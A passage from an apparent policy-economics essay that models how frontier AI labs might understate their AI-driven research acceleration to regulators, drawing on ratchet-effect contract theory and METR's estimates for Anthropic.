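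$$\theta - m = \frac{1}{k}\left[\frac{c\lambda}{r+\lambda} - v\right]$$

With $c$ = 1, λ = 0.5, $r$ = 0.1, $v$ = 0.3 and $k$ = 2, the understatement is 0.27, so a lab whose true factor is 2.0 would report 1.73. The table changes one parameter at a time.

| Change | Understatement | Report when the truth is 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 1.73 |
| λ falls to 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| λ rises to 1 | 0.30 | 1.70 |
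| Obligations cost twice as much ($c$ = 2) | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Misreporting costs four times as much ($k$ = 8) | 0.07 | 1.93 |
| The lab cares much less about the future ($r$ = 0.5) | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| A high report earns nothing ($v$ = 0) | 0.42 | 1.58 |
| A high report earns four times as much ($v$ = 1.2) | −0.18 | 2.18 |

The lab overstates in the last row, as it does whenever $v$ is above 0.83, the present cost of the extra obligations. A young company about to sell shares might well be in that position, so the model doesn't predict that every lab will understate.

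Confidential reporting increases understatement in this model. A high figure in a confidential filing, like those that ARI and the FRONTIER Act call for, would impress nobody outside the government, so $v$ falls to zero and the understatement rises from 0.27 to 0.42. If the lab also published a figure that had no effect on its obligations, at the same cost of misreporting, it would overstate that one by $v/k$ and announce 2.15. The regulator would see both this figure and the 1.58 in the confidential filing, and should ask the lab why they differ.

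### A correct trend at the wrong level

The true factor θ does not appear on the right-hand side of the formula, so the lab understates by the same amount whatever θ is. If its true factor goes from 1.4 to 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0, it reports 1.13, 1.33, 1.53 and 1.73, each 0.27 too low. As with the tractor factory, the regulator sees how much the factor grows each year but not its true level.

An accurate trend is somewhat useful, since a regulator mostly wants to know whether things are speeding up. But a rule that takes effect at a fixed number needs an accurate level too. The reports also overstate percentage growth, since the reported factor grew by 53% over those four reports while the true factor grew by 43%.

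The trend is also right only while the lab's incentives stay the same. Suppose the lab prepares to go public and $v$ rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The understatement shrinks to 0.07, and a lab whose true factor is still 2.0 reports 1.93 instead of 1.73. The regulator sees an acceleration when only the lab's finances have changed. A regulator who knew $c$, $r$, $v$, $k$ and λ could correct for this by adding the understatement back, but it sets only λ itself.

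### Obligations that never fall

The gap stays constant only if the rule treats rises and falls alike. Suppose instead that the obligation always equals the highest factor the lab has ever reported, and that the lab's true factor rises sharply in year two, falls, and returns to its peak in year five. The table compares honest reports with a series in which the lab reports 1.6 in year two and its true factor in all the other years.

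| Year | True factor | Obligation after honest reports | Obligation after reporting 1.6 in year two | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 6 | – | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 |

The true factor in year one was 1.4, which sets the obligation for year two. One low report reduces the total obligation over the next three years by 1.6 units.

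With the same costs as before, 1.6 is also the best year-two report for a lab that reports honestly in the other years. Lowering the report from 2.2 to 1.8 reduces the lab's obligation in all three following years, and lowering it further to 1.6 reduces the obligation in two of them. Below 1.6 the lab would save only in year three, because its honest report that year raises the obligation to 1.6 anyway, and that saving is smaller than the added cost of misreporting.

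The same tactic achieves much less under steady growth. Suppose the true factor goes 1.4, 2.2, 3.0, 3.8, and the lab again reports 1.6 in year two. This saves it 0.6 in year three, but its obligation in year four is 3.0 whatever it reported in year two, so it gains only a year's delay. At a discount rate of 10%, the 0.6 is worth 0.55 in year two, and the lab gives up 0.54 in misreporting costs and lost investor interest. The understatement is barely worthwhile, although a smaller one of 0.3 would still leave the lab better off.

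A floor therefore gives a lab the strongest reason to hide a surge when the lab expects it to be temporary. The regulator would see a gradual rise in the reported figures of 1.4, 1.6, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.2, with no sign that the lab had already reached 2.2 three years before reporting it. But a lab can't be sure that a surge will pass, and if it thinks there is a good chance that progress will stay fast, it expects to gain less from hiding the surge.

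### Thresholds

Now suppose that a lab reporting 2 or more takes on duties costing $C$, that there are no other obligations, and that investors don't care. A lab with a true factor above 2 can avoid the duties by reporting a hair under 2, which costs $\frac{k}{2}(\theta-2)^2$. It gains from doing so as long as that is less than $C$, or

$$\theta < 2 + \sqrt{\frac{2C}{k}}$$

With $k$ = 2 and $C$ = 0.25, every lab with a true factor between 2 and 2.5 reports just under the line at 2. Labs above 2.5 report honestly, since they must take on the duties anyway and would save nothing by reporting a lower figure. No reports therefore fall between 2 and 2.5. If the duties cost four times as much, the range of true factors that labs understate doubles in width, running from 2 to 3.

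With hundreds of firms, a regulator could spot the pile-up in a chart. But only a handful of labs would file, and a single report of 1.95 looks much the same whether or not it is true. It might be easier to notice something odd in one lab's reports over time. If the true factor goes 1.9, 2.1, 2.3, 2.45, 2.7, the lab reports 1.9, then about 2 for three years, then 2.7. The increase is reported three years late and looks like a sudden jump. Making the duties permanent wouldn't prevent this, because each year of delay would still let the lab avoid them for a year.

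### Steep costs for sudden changes

A lab may mind a sudden increase in its obligations more than a high level of them. It can't hire and train fifty security staff in a month, for example. Suppose raising the reported factor by Δ in one year adds Δ² to the lab's burden. If the true factor jumps from 1.4 to 2.2 and the lab reports the whole increase of 0.8 at once, that adds 0.64. Two yearly steps of 0.4 add 0.32 in total, and four of 0.2 add 0.16.

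The lab then has a reason to smooth its reports, and it may overstate its automation in some years and understate it in others. If it knows that a much stronger model will be ready next year, it could slightly overstate this year's automation so that the jump looks smaller. Its average over several years might be accurate, but the regulator would get the timing wrong, mistaking a rapid change for a slow one while there was still time to respond.

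ARI's four-day notice for material shifts in automation could have a similar but milder effect. A lab could avoid the notice, and the attention that comes with it, if its measurements moved only a little each quarter.

### Where a lower figure could come from

A lab that wants to report 1.73 needs a calculation that gives that figure, and METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how many calculations are available. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many benchmarks. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR also tested that result with other methods, and a lab that wanted a low figure could pick from the same methods.

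To set a baseline, a lab has to decide where the old period ends and the new one begins. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two of Anthropic's estimates from spring 2026. If the break comes at Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, growth in the index rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. If it comes at Opus 4.6, from February 2026, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times. The new rates differ so much because the later break leaves only the two months up to Mythos Preview, which was a big jump.

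A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later speedup look bigger than it is, as Brinsa noted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), an account of METR's findings. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) guards against this by also comparing progress with the fastest extended stretch before AI contributed much. This precaution is sensible, but it gives a lower figure. For example, if the fastest stretch had run at 20 points a year, the 1.86 would become 1.44.

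A lab could also argue that it was only catching up with a competitor. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread still running in November 2026, pointed out that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If Anthropic's speedup was the same one a year late, the right baseline might be OpenAI's pace since 2024, which would put Anthropic's acceleration factor only a little above one. METR's redacted evidence may well answer this argument, but an outsider can't tell, and a lab could make the argument in good faith.

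**Which models count.** METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from every developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Leaving out unreleased models also lowers the figure, to about 1.7 according to Mowshowitz.

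Whether the data include unreleased models also affects what kind of change they seem to show. With public models alone, one can argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. A lab that took this view could report no lasting acceleration and promise to look again next year. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph for several subsets of models, such as the public ones or the Opus series. One version that matched the data quite well had a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

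A lab could make its progress look slower by changing the index it reports. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for an AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold gain. If a lab's models improved at a constant rate in some deeper sense, their time horizon would grow very fast for a while and then more slowly. The lab could switch to reporting the time horizon just as that slower growth began.

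Switching methods between reports is probably the most effective trick, because it distorts the trend as well as the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time of models' time horizons changes by less than 10% under any of the methods tried, but that counting people's failed attempts at the tasks raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If a lab counted failed attempts in its first report but not in its second, a real doubling of its models' time horizon would appear as a rise of only 36% to 56%.

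The same index can also produce different results under different statistical assumptions. METR's spread of 1.1 to 2.9 came from changing what it assumed about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, as Brinsa reported. Chan and colleagues warn that the software around a model, which lets it use tools and work in steps, can also change its test results. A lab could get a lower score by testing its model with last year's software.

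A lab could lower its reported figure by choosing an earlier cut-off date. According to Kwa, Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. A report that stopped at the end of March would give 5.8, and one that stopped at the end of June would give 8. The average of the three quarters is 5.4, and a lab that always reported such an average would be smoothing its figures by a method many statisticians would approve of.

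METR dated each unreleased model to the day when most Anthropic employees could use it. Under this rule, a lab whose reporting year ended in December could move a strong new model into the next year's report by limiting it to a small team until January. The lab wouldn't need to alter any records, because most staff really wouldn't have had access before then.

A lag of a few months can hide a lot of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, assessed the risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15. At about 29 index points a year, Anthropic would have gained around nine points between those dates, which used to take it seven months.

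**A lab can understate its result by quoting the low end of a range.** METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so anyone who believes the estimate can truthfully say "at least 1.5". The interval is narrower than the full uncertainty, since it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. METR said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Caution is a respectable reason to quote the low end, and a lab that only wants to avoid a threshold can give the same reason.

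If the form covers only acceleration caused by AI, a lab can lower its answer without changing its estimate of the overall pace by crediting more of the acceleration to extra computing power or good hiring. METR guessed that about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration came from AI. With an overall factor of 1.9, 80% of the extra 0.9 gives an AI factor of 1.72. Tadepalli's analysis put AI's share below half, which would give less than 1.45. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

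Per-person figures depend on whom the lab counts. Anthropic counts anyone who wrote code in the past twelve months as an active contributor, so if its sales staff began writing small scripts with AI, the average could fall even as its engineers sped up. Kwa thought such changes were unlikely to matter much in Anthropic's case. A lab could more easily understate its progress through a staff survey. In May 2026 METR criticised a survey in one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. If a survey asks only whether AI could replace a researcher outright, everyone may answer "no" even in a year when AI took over half of their work.

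### False statements and defensible choices

Most of these choices involve no false statement. A lab could explain its method fully and pass an audit of its arithmetic, yet still report less automation than it believes it has.

| What the lab chooses | A defensible choice | A false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Comparing with its fastest earlier stretch, and saying so | Calling a period "before AI" when AI already did much of the research |
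| Index | Using a published benchmark on which it has improved slowly | Dropping tasks after seeing the scores and calling the set complete |
| Cut-off date | Covering the models that staff could use by June 30 | Recording that staff got a model in July when they got it in June |
| Point in a range | Writing "at least 1.5" and giving the range | Calling 1.5 its best estimate when its own analysts say 1.9 |
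| Share due to AI | Publishing an estimate that credits much of the gain to extra computing power | Crediting it to extra computing power that the lab never bought |
| Survey | Asking about whole jobs and not hours saved | Knowingly counting missing answers as "no" |

Some errors are simple mistakes. METR also found that the summary of Anthropic's survey had counted one missing response as a negative one, which could easily have been accidental. Such an error still matters in a small survey. If 20 people were asked, one answer would change the result by five percentage points.

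*Truth and Deception* separates two penalties that the simple model combines. One grows as a statement moves further from the literal truth. The other grows as the audience's belief moves further from the truth, even if nobody said anything false. A lab whose best estimate is 1.9 incurs no penalty of the first kind by reporting "at least 1.5". It may incur the second if the regulator concludes that the answer is 1.5, later learns the lab's actual estimate, and stops trusting the lab.

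The illustrative model can take in defensible choices with one more number. Suppose the lab can defend any figure within a distance $w$ of the truth at no cost, and pays the squared penalty only on what lies beyond. It then uses up the whole of the free range before it risks anything:

$$\theta - m = w + \frac{1}{k}\left[\frac{c\lambda}{r+\lambda} - v\right]$$

Let $w$ be 0.4, the distance from METR's main estimate to the bottom of its interval. With the other numbers as before, the understatement is 0.67, and the lab reports a true factor of 2.0 as 1.33. If the government made the penalty for misreporting ten times as large, the understatement would fall only to 0.43, whereas without the free range it would fall from 0.27 to 0.03. Heavier penalties don't reduce the 0.4 that comes from the free range, because the lab can understate by that much without making a false statement.

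A free range also makes reports less stable. The lab reports the bottom of the range if higher obligations would cost it more than investors would pay, and the top if they would cost it less. When $v$ rises from 0.80 to 0.87, its report jumps from 1.58 to 2.42, though nothing about its research has changed. It could defend nearly all of either figure.

The range also makes more labs bunch below a threshold. In the earlier example, labs with true factors of up to 2.5 reported just under 2. If labs can also subtract 0.4 without any downside, those with true factors of up to 2.9 will report just under 2.

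A regulator could shrink $w$ by fixing the baseline, the index and the cut-off date before it knew what result each choice would give, or by asking for results under several methods. The lab's own best estimate would be harder to get, because staff who expect the regulator to ask for it might avoid writing one down.

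## What a regulator learns when it cannot bind itself

The regulator in the preceding model followed a fixed formula and believed whatever the lab reported. A real regulator would probably read the report, decide how far to trust it, and then set whatever obligations seemed right at the time. The lab would expect this when it chose what to report.

Freixas and colleagues analysed the ratchet effect in a 1983 report that became a journal article in 1985. Their planner sets a factory's terms for one year, sees the output, and can then set any terms for the next. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, did the same for a regulated firm and allowed for many more levels of efficiency. In both models the firm foresees how the regulator will react, and the regulator knows this. The firm therefore can't mislead the regulator on average, though it can keep the regulator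 uncertain about how efficient the firm is.

### Two labs and two years

Suppose a lab is either fast or slow, and only the lab knows which. It reports at the end of year one, and the regulator then sets the lab's obligations for year two. If the regulator knew the lab was fast, it would require tests, audits and security measures costing the lab $10 million. If it knew the lab was slow, it would require only $2 million worth. A fast lab that passes for slow therefore saves $8 million. With a discount factor of 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now, so the saving is worth $7.2 million today.

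The fast lab will report honestly only if a false report costs it at least $7.2 million or an honest one earns it that much. If audits catch one false report in four, the fine has to be at least $28.8 million.

This assumes that the regulator believes low reports, but the regulator knows that a fast lab is tempted to send one. Suppose that half of all labs are fast. If every lab reports that it is slow, the reports contain no information, and the regulator might set every lab's obligations at the average, $6 million. A fast lab then saves only $4 million by reporting that it is slow, or $3.6 million in today's money.

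The outcome depends on how much the fast lab would lose by filing a false report, counting expected fines, awkward methods and lost investor interest. The table is for a regulator that always weights the $10 million and the $2 million by the chance that the lab is fast.

| Cost of a false report | How often fast labs report "slow" | Obligations after a low report |
|---|---|---|
| Below $3.6 million | Always | $6 million |
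| $5 million | 44% of the time | $4.4 million |
| $6 million | 20% of the time | $3.3 million |
| Above $7.2 million | Never | $2 million |

In the middle rows, fast labs hide only some of the time. Suppose a false report costs $5 million. If all fast labs sent one, each would save only $3.6 million, so some would stop. If none did, the regulator would trust low reports completely, and a false one would save $7.2 million, so some would start. Hiding saves exactly what it costs when fast labs do it 44% of the time. About 31% of low reports then come from fast labs, and the regulator sets obligations of $4.4 million. As more fast labs report honestly, the regulator trusts low reports more and a false one saves more, so a false report must cost more to deter the labs that still hide.

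Freixas and colleagues found the same three outcomes for a planner and a factory. The two types of factory can act alike (pooling) or differently (separating), or the productive type can randomize between the two. Each first-year bonus leads to exactly one of these outcomes. A productive factory that holds back output to hide its type gives up part of its bonus, so a higher bonus usually makes hiding more costly. The planner may therefore offer a higher bonus in the first year than it would if there were no second year.

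Slow labs in the AI example have more to lose from being imitated than unproductive factories do in that model. The planner leaves an unproductive factory with no profit in year two regardless of what the planner believes, so the factory doesn't care who imitates it. But when every lab reports "slow", a truly slow lab has obligations of $6 million instead of $2 million. It would pay up to $3.6 million today to prove that it was slow, perhaps by inviting auditors in. If slow labs did this, a lab that kept auditors out would look fast. This works only if auditors can tell slow labs from fast ones.

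### Paying for an honest report

The regulator could instead pay $7.2 million to any lab that reports being fast, but a slow lab might then make the same claim. If it stayed, it would break even, because the extra obligations in year two would cost it as much as it had received. If it took the payment and left the regulator's reach, it would avoid those extra obligations and also the $2 million of obligations that an honest slow lab bears. It would then be $9 million better off in today's money than if it had reported honestly, minus whatever it lost by leaving.

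Economists call this strategy "take the money and run", and it also appears in private contracts. In the model in *A Theory of Contracts with Limited Enforcement* (Martimort, Semenov and Stole, 2015), a high-cost seller may be tempted to trade large volumes at high prices early and then break the contract.

A leading AI lab would lose far more than $9 million by leaving the American market. The problem is more realistic for a developer that is about to give up on frontier models anyway. Under ARI's blueprint, for instance, a developer that cut its spending on training far enough could fall outside the rules. The reward could also be quicker approvals or government contracts instead of cash. If labs got these for reporting fast progress, a slow lab could report fast progress, collect them and then leave.

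The regulator could withhold the reward until the lab had met its year-two obligations, which would stop a slow lab from taking the reward and leaving. But the fast lab would then have to trust a regulator that can't bind itself and would have little reason to pay once it had the report.

### Promising both labs the same obligations

Now suppose the regulator can make a binding promise that every lab's obligations in year two will cost $6 million, whatever the lab reports. A fast lab then loses nothing by reporting honestly. Both labs bear the same costs as they would if everyone reported "slow", but the regulator now knows which lab is fast. It could use that information to prepare for emergencies or to advise Congress.

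But the obligations no longer fit the risk. The fast lab has $4 million less in safeguards than the regulator thinks it needs, and the slow lab has $4 million more. The regulator knows which lab is short, so it would be tempted to break its promise.

Laffont and Tirole found that a regulator able to commit should make a similar promise, offering the firm the same terms in both years and ignoring in the second what it learned in the first. They explained why in an earlier version of the paper (Laffont and Tirole, 1985). A plan with different terms in the two years is equivalent to a lottery between two one-year plans. Extra effort gets harder the more a firm is already doing, so the regulator does better by giving the firm the average of the two plans every year. Unlike a flat $6 million, their scheme still has efficient and inefficient firms choose different contracts, but each firm knows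 from the start what its choice will mean in both years.

Freixas and colleagues pointed out that a planner never does worse by being able to commit, since it could always promise to do what it would have done anyway. They then asked why planners so rarely commit. A planner might not see the benefit, and its successor might not feel bound. Detailed plans for many factories over many years also take a lot of work to write. The planner may also learn about a factory in other ways, so a promise would have to spell out how the planner would respond to every kind of news.

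An AI regulator would face a severe form of the last problem. In January it might promise to hold a lab's obligations steady for two years, and in March a security incident might show that the lab's models were far more dangerous than anyone thought. Elections make such promises even harder to keep. Laffont and Tirole's simplest reason for ruling out commitment was that "the current administration cannot bind future ones". An official who expects to leave soon also gains less from information that will mostly help a successor, and so will offer less in return for honest reports.

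### How much pooling to expect

Laffont and Tirole write the cost of the firm's project in year $t$ as

$$c_t = \beta - e_t$$

Here $\beta$ is the firm's type, a built-in cost that stays the same in both years, and $e_t$ is its effort to save money. The regulator sees only $c_t$, pays it, and gives the firm an extra payment that can depend on $c_t$. The firm may quit before either year. The extra payments come out of taxes, which do some economic damage, so the regulator wants to keep the payments low. If the regulator learns $\beta$ exactly, it will leave the firm no profit in year two.

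The paper first shows that if $\beta$ can take any value in a continuous range, no year-one payment scheme has an equilibrium in which every type of firm chooses a different cost. Full separation is also impossible over any stretch of the range, however small.

To see why, suppose types did separate, and consider a firm with a built-in cost of 10. It could produce at the cost chosen by a firm at 10.01. This would hardly hurt it in year one, since a tiny move away from its best choice makes almost no difference. In year two the regulator would believe its built-in cost was 10.01, and the firm could meet the terms with 0.01 less effort. The loss shrinks with the square of the gap between the two firms, while the gain shrinks only in proportion to it, so the firm can always find a neighbour close enough to be worth imitating.

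If the regulator tried to prevent this by paying much more for slightly lower costs, the firm at 10.01 would imitate the one at 10, collect the larger payment, and quit before the tougher terms took effect. No payment scheme deters both kinds of imitation at once.

A regulator can separate the types when there are only a few, as in the two-lab example when a false report costs more than $7.2 million. Laffont and Tirole found that as the number of types grows, the regulator must ask for more and more extreme costs to separate them, which can't be worthwhile.

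The second result concerns a regulator that already knows $\beta$ fairly well. If the range of possible values is narrow enough, the regulator can't do better than complete pooling unless at least 99% of firms choose the same cost or the outcome is extremely complicated, with the best choice switching between two costs infinitely many times along the range. The same holds for any other share below 100%, though a higher share may require a narrower range. Even in the complicated case, some firms from nearly opposite ends of the range choose the same cost.

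Separating nearly identical firms is not worthwhile here because the costs they choose must still be far apart. If the burden of effort is $\alpha e^2/2$ and firms sort themselves into ordered groups, any two groups' costs must differ by at least the discount factor divided by $\alpha$. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\alpha$ = 1, the gap is at least 0.9, while the ideal amount of effort is only 1. If the best and worst firms differ by just 0.05, the regulator has to push some firms' costs almost a full unit away from others' to tell them apart, when treating them all alike would have lost very little.

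Laffont and Tirole couldn't prove that complete pooling is best in this case, and they built an example of a complicated scheme that might have been better. Sun (2007), in *A Note on the Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, showed that the regulator would do better than in their example by sorting firms into ordered groups. This rules out their example as the best scheme, but not every complicated scheme.

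Under pooling, the regulator sets one cost target for all firms, which efficient firms meet easily and inefficient ones strain to meet. Average effort does not necessarily fall. In a standard special case, it is the same in year one as it would be with commitment. A single safety standard for all AI labs might similarly require too little of the fastest lab and too much of the slowest.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concluded from this work that a regulator unable to sign long-term contracts should use weaker incentives and learn about the firm gradually. It will learn quickly about a complex, unprofitable business and more slowly about a simple, profitable one.

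### Which assumptions hold for AI labs

| Assumption in Laffont and Tirole's model | Does it hold for AI labs? |
|---|---|
| The regulator can revise its terms freely | Mostly, since the federal proposals rely on officials' judgement |
| Outsiders can't see the firm's type | Largely |
| The firm knows its own type | Only roughly |
| The type never changes | No, though a fast lab will probably still be fast next year |
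| The regulator sees the firm's cost exactly | No, since the lab helps choose how to calculate its figure |
| The regulator pays the firm | Not under the proposals described earlier |
| The firm can quit at little cost | Not if it is a leading lab |
| The relationship lasts two years | No, reports would continue for many years |
| The regulator deals with one firm | No, it would deal with a handful |

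Outsiders still see little of how labs use AI internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found that internal models used to automate research face limited outside oversight. It proposed a list of facts about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance that developers could include in their regular private reports under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code. The more of these facts a regulator could verify, the less a lab would gain from misstating its headline number.

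A lab can look slow by changing its reporting method, whereas a firm in Laffont and Tirole's model has to run up real costs to look inefficient. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) describes similar freedom under Europe's rules for high-risk AI systems, which give a continuously monitored company some discretion over when it reports, how it defines its measures and which people they cover. This discretion makes it easier for a fast lab to appear slow, so there may be more pooling than in the original model.

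If a lab's type can change over time, the ratchet is weaker but still exists. Suppose a fast lab has a 75% chance of still being fast next year, and a slow lab has a 25% chance of becoming fast. The regulator would then set obligations of $8 million for a lab it knew had been fast and $4 million for one it knew had been slow. A fast lab that passed for slow would save $3.6 million in today's money, half as much as before. Laffont and Tirole found that when the type is almost constant, full separation, even where possible, is worse for the regulator than the best scheme with complete pooling. Most later theory keeps the type fixed, but Banchio and Yang (2021), in *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment*, let it change and found a ratchet effect that comes from the link between one period's value and the next.

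The biggest difference from Laffont and Tirole's model is that a leading lab can't easily quit. In their model, a firm loses nothing when others think it slightly more efficient than it is, because it can leave. They noted that in ordinary signalling models, in which people reveal hidden facts by giving something up, the firm loses as much from that mistake as it gains from being thought slightly less efficient, and full separation is often possible. Without the option to leave, their proof that full separation is impossible no longer works.

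The model of one lab's report illustrates how reports could separate labs without being honest. If a regulator knew that every lab understated by 0.27, it would read a report of 1.73 as 2.0 and so learn each lab's true figure from a false report. A lab that honestly reported 2.0 would seem to be at 2.27, so labs would have to keep understating to avoid looking faster than they were.

In practice, labs understate their progress by different amounts, so a report of 1.73 might come from a cautious lab at 1.8 or a bold one at 2.4. Laffont and Tirole's first result therefore doesn't prove that AI labs must hide their progress, but a regulator would probably have trouble telling these two labs apart.

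Their second result fits AI even less well for now, since it applies when the regulator is already nearly certain. When estimates are as far apart as METR's are for Anthropic, treating every lab alike could be a serious mistake, and honest reports would be very useful.

### Longer relationships and several labs

The two-year models suggest that a regulator learns part of the truth in the first year and more in the second. Gerardi and Maestri (2020), in *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect*, found that this may not happen in a relationship with no fixed end. They studied an employer that can offer only short contracts to a worker whose productivity it doesn't know. If both are fairly impatient, the employer can learn the worker's productivity within a limited number of periods. If both are very patient, the employer either learns nothing or dismisses unproductive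 workers at the start.

The employer's choice between these depends on its initial belief about the worker. Suppose a worker known to be unproductive would earn the employer 60 per period and one known to be productive would earn it 100. If the employer puts the chance that the worker is productive below 60%, it offers a contract that both types accept and never finds out which type it has. Above 60%, it offers terms that only a productive worker will accept.

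Patience matters because a worker who reveals high productivity now suffers for it in every later period. In the AI example, suppose a fast lab could save $8 million every year from year two onwards by appearing slow. At a discount factor of 0.9, those savings are worth $72 million today, ten times the amount in the two-year version. If the regulator paid a reward that large up front, a slow lab that took it and left would gain $90 million, minus what it lost by leaving.

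Dismissing unproductive workers also has a rough equivalent in AI regulation. Freixas and colleagues had already found that a planner might close less productive factories to make the others reveal their productivity, even if it would have kept both kinds open when planning for a single year. An AI regulator could give every frontier lab the $10 million obligations. A fast lab would then have nothing to gain by passing for slow. But slow labs would have to pay for safeguards they didn't need or stop building frontier models, which would leave the market to the fastest labs.

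These results change if the employer can make new offers to a worker who has turned everything down. In Gerardi and Maestri's model, many more outcomes then become possible, including one in which a patient employer does almost as well as if it could commit. This version seems closer to AI regulation, because a lab and its regulator still have to deal with each other after a dispute. However, the worker's bargaining power comes from being able to refuse bad terms. A lab can't refuse to follow a law, although it can go to court or withdraw from voluntary testing.

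Having several labs could also help. *Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2024) models one employer and many workers, all of whom can see whether it keeps its promises. If it mistreats one worker who has revealed high productivity, the rest stop revealing theirs. The employer therefore has a reason to keep its word as long as it still has something to learn. When this works, a few more productive workers reveal themselves each period until all have. Each gets a reward spread over several periods, because a single large payment would tempt unproductive workers to take it and quit. After that, the employer uses what it has learned to leave the worker with no extra profit.

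The employer has a reason to keep its promises only if future information is worth more to it than the rewards it has to keep giving. Ekmekci and colleagues also assume a continuum of workers, so there are always more to come. With five labs, the regulator would have nothing more to learn once the last one had revealed itself, and it could stop rewarding that lab. The last lab would foresee this and stay quiet, which would weaken the regulator's reason to keep its promise to the fourth, and so on. This problem may be less severe in AI because labs change quickly. Even a lab that was honest last year has something new to report this year, so the regulator still has a reason to treat it well.

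The other labs would also need to notice a broken promise. That is difficult when filings are confidential, as they would be under ARI's plan and the FRONTIER Act. If the regulator quietly ordered one lab to report more often, the other labs might never know. They would notice if the regulator tightened a standard for everyone, but they might not know whose report had caused the change.

A legislature could also choose a regulator with less reason to go easy on slow firms. *Consumer Standards as a Strategic Device to Mitigate Ratchet Effects* shows that an independent regulator that cares only about consumers can fill this role, so efficient firms gain less by exaggerating their costs. In the AI example, suppose a strict safety agency gave slow labs obligations of $5 million instead of $2 million. A fast lab would then save only $4.5 million in today's money by passing for slow. But slow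 labs would spend $3 million more on safeguards than their risk calls for.

A regulator that can keep a promise still has to convince the labs that it can. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) studies a principal who privately knows how firmly it can bind itself, and finds that the outcome is as bad as if it were the type least able to commit. A regulator that intended to hold every lab at $6 million might therefore get no more honesty than one that planned to raise the fast lab to $10 million, unless it could show the labs that it could not change its mind.

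## When the lab does not know its own speedup either

A fast lab can pretend to be slow only if it knows that it is fast, and labs may not know their own speed very well. The developers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong about whether AI was speeding them up, and people inside Anthropic disagree about what caused its recent acceleration. But a ratchet can form even when the lab and the regulator are equally unsure, as long as both learn from the same noisy results and the lab can secretly influence those results.

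*The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar, 2014) gives the example of a factory with new equipment, where neither the workers nor the managers know yet how much work is reasonable to expect. If the workers put in less effort, the managers may conclude that the job is hard and expect less next time.

### One year of learning

Suppose a lab and its regulator both start the year thinking that the lab's acceleration factor is about 2.0. Their uncertainty follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4, so they see about a two-in-three chance that the true factor is between 1.6 and 2.4. At the end of the year they both see a measurement of the factor, with a random error that also has a standard deviation of 0.4.

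The old estimate and the new figure are equally reliable, so each gets half the weight. A measured 2.4 would raise the estimate to 2.2. In general, the weight on the new figure is

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\sigma_\theta$ is the standard deviation of the initial uncertainty and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ that of the measurement error. This is the revision weight again, but now it comes from the statistics instead of from an official's choice.

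Suppose the lab can lower the measured figure by an amount $a$ without the regulator seeing how. For example, it might give its AI agents less computing power than is optimal, which slows its research a little. Assume that lowering the figure by $a$ costs the lab $10 million × $a^2$. Each unit of the regulator's estimate costs the lab $10 million in obligations the following year, and the discount factor is again 0.9.

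1. Lowering the figure by one unit lowers the estimate by 0.5.
2. That saves the lab $5 million next year, or $4.5 million in today's money.
3. The cost of lowering the figure a little further is $20 million × $a$ per unit.
4. The saving and the cost are equal when $a$ is 0.225, so the lab stops there.

The regulator can work through the same steps, so it adds 0.225 back before updating its estimate. If the true speedup is 2.0, the measured figure will be 1.775 on average, and the regulator will read it as 2.0. The lab will have spent about $0.5 million without misleading the regulator.

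But if the lab stopped distorting the figure, it would look faster than it was, like the lab that honestly reported 2.0 in the earlier model. The estimate would rise by half of 0.225, to about 2.11, and the extra obligations would cost the lab $1.0 million in today's money, twice what it saved by stopping. The lab and the regulator would both be better off if the regulator could see that the lab had stopped.

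### Better measurement and longer regimes

The distortion grows as the measurement gets more precise, because the regulator then relies on it more.

| Standard deviation of measurement error | Weight on the new figure (λ) | Distortion | Cost to the lab |
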